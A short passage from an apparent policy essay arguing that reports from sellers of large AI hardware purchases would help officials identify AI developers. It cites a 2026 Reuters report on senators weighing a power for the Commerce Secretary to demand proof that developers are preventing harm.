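An owner's report is better than a seller's on almost every point, but a dishonest owner can simply not file one. Congress has been more interested in putting duties on developers than on sellers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary would need to know who the developers are to use that power.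 With sales reports, officials could compare large hardware buyers with known developers and ask the other buyers what they bought the machines for.
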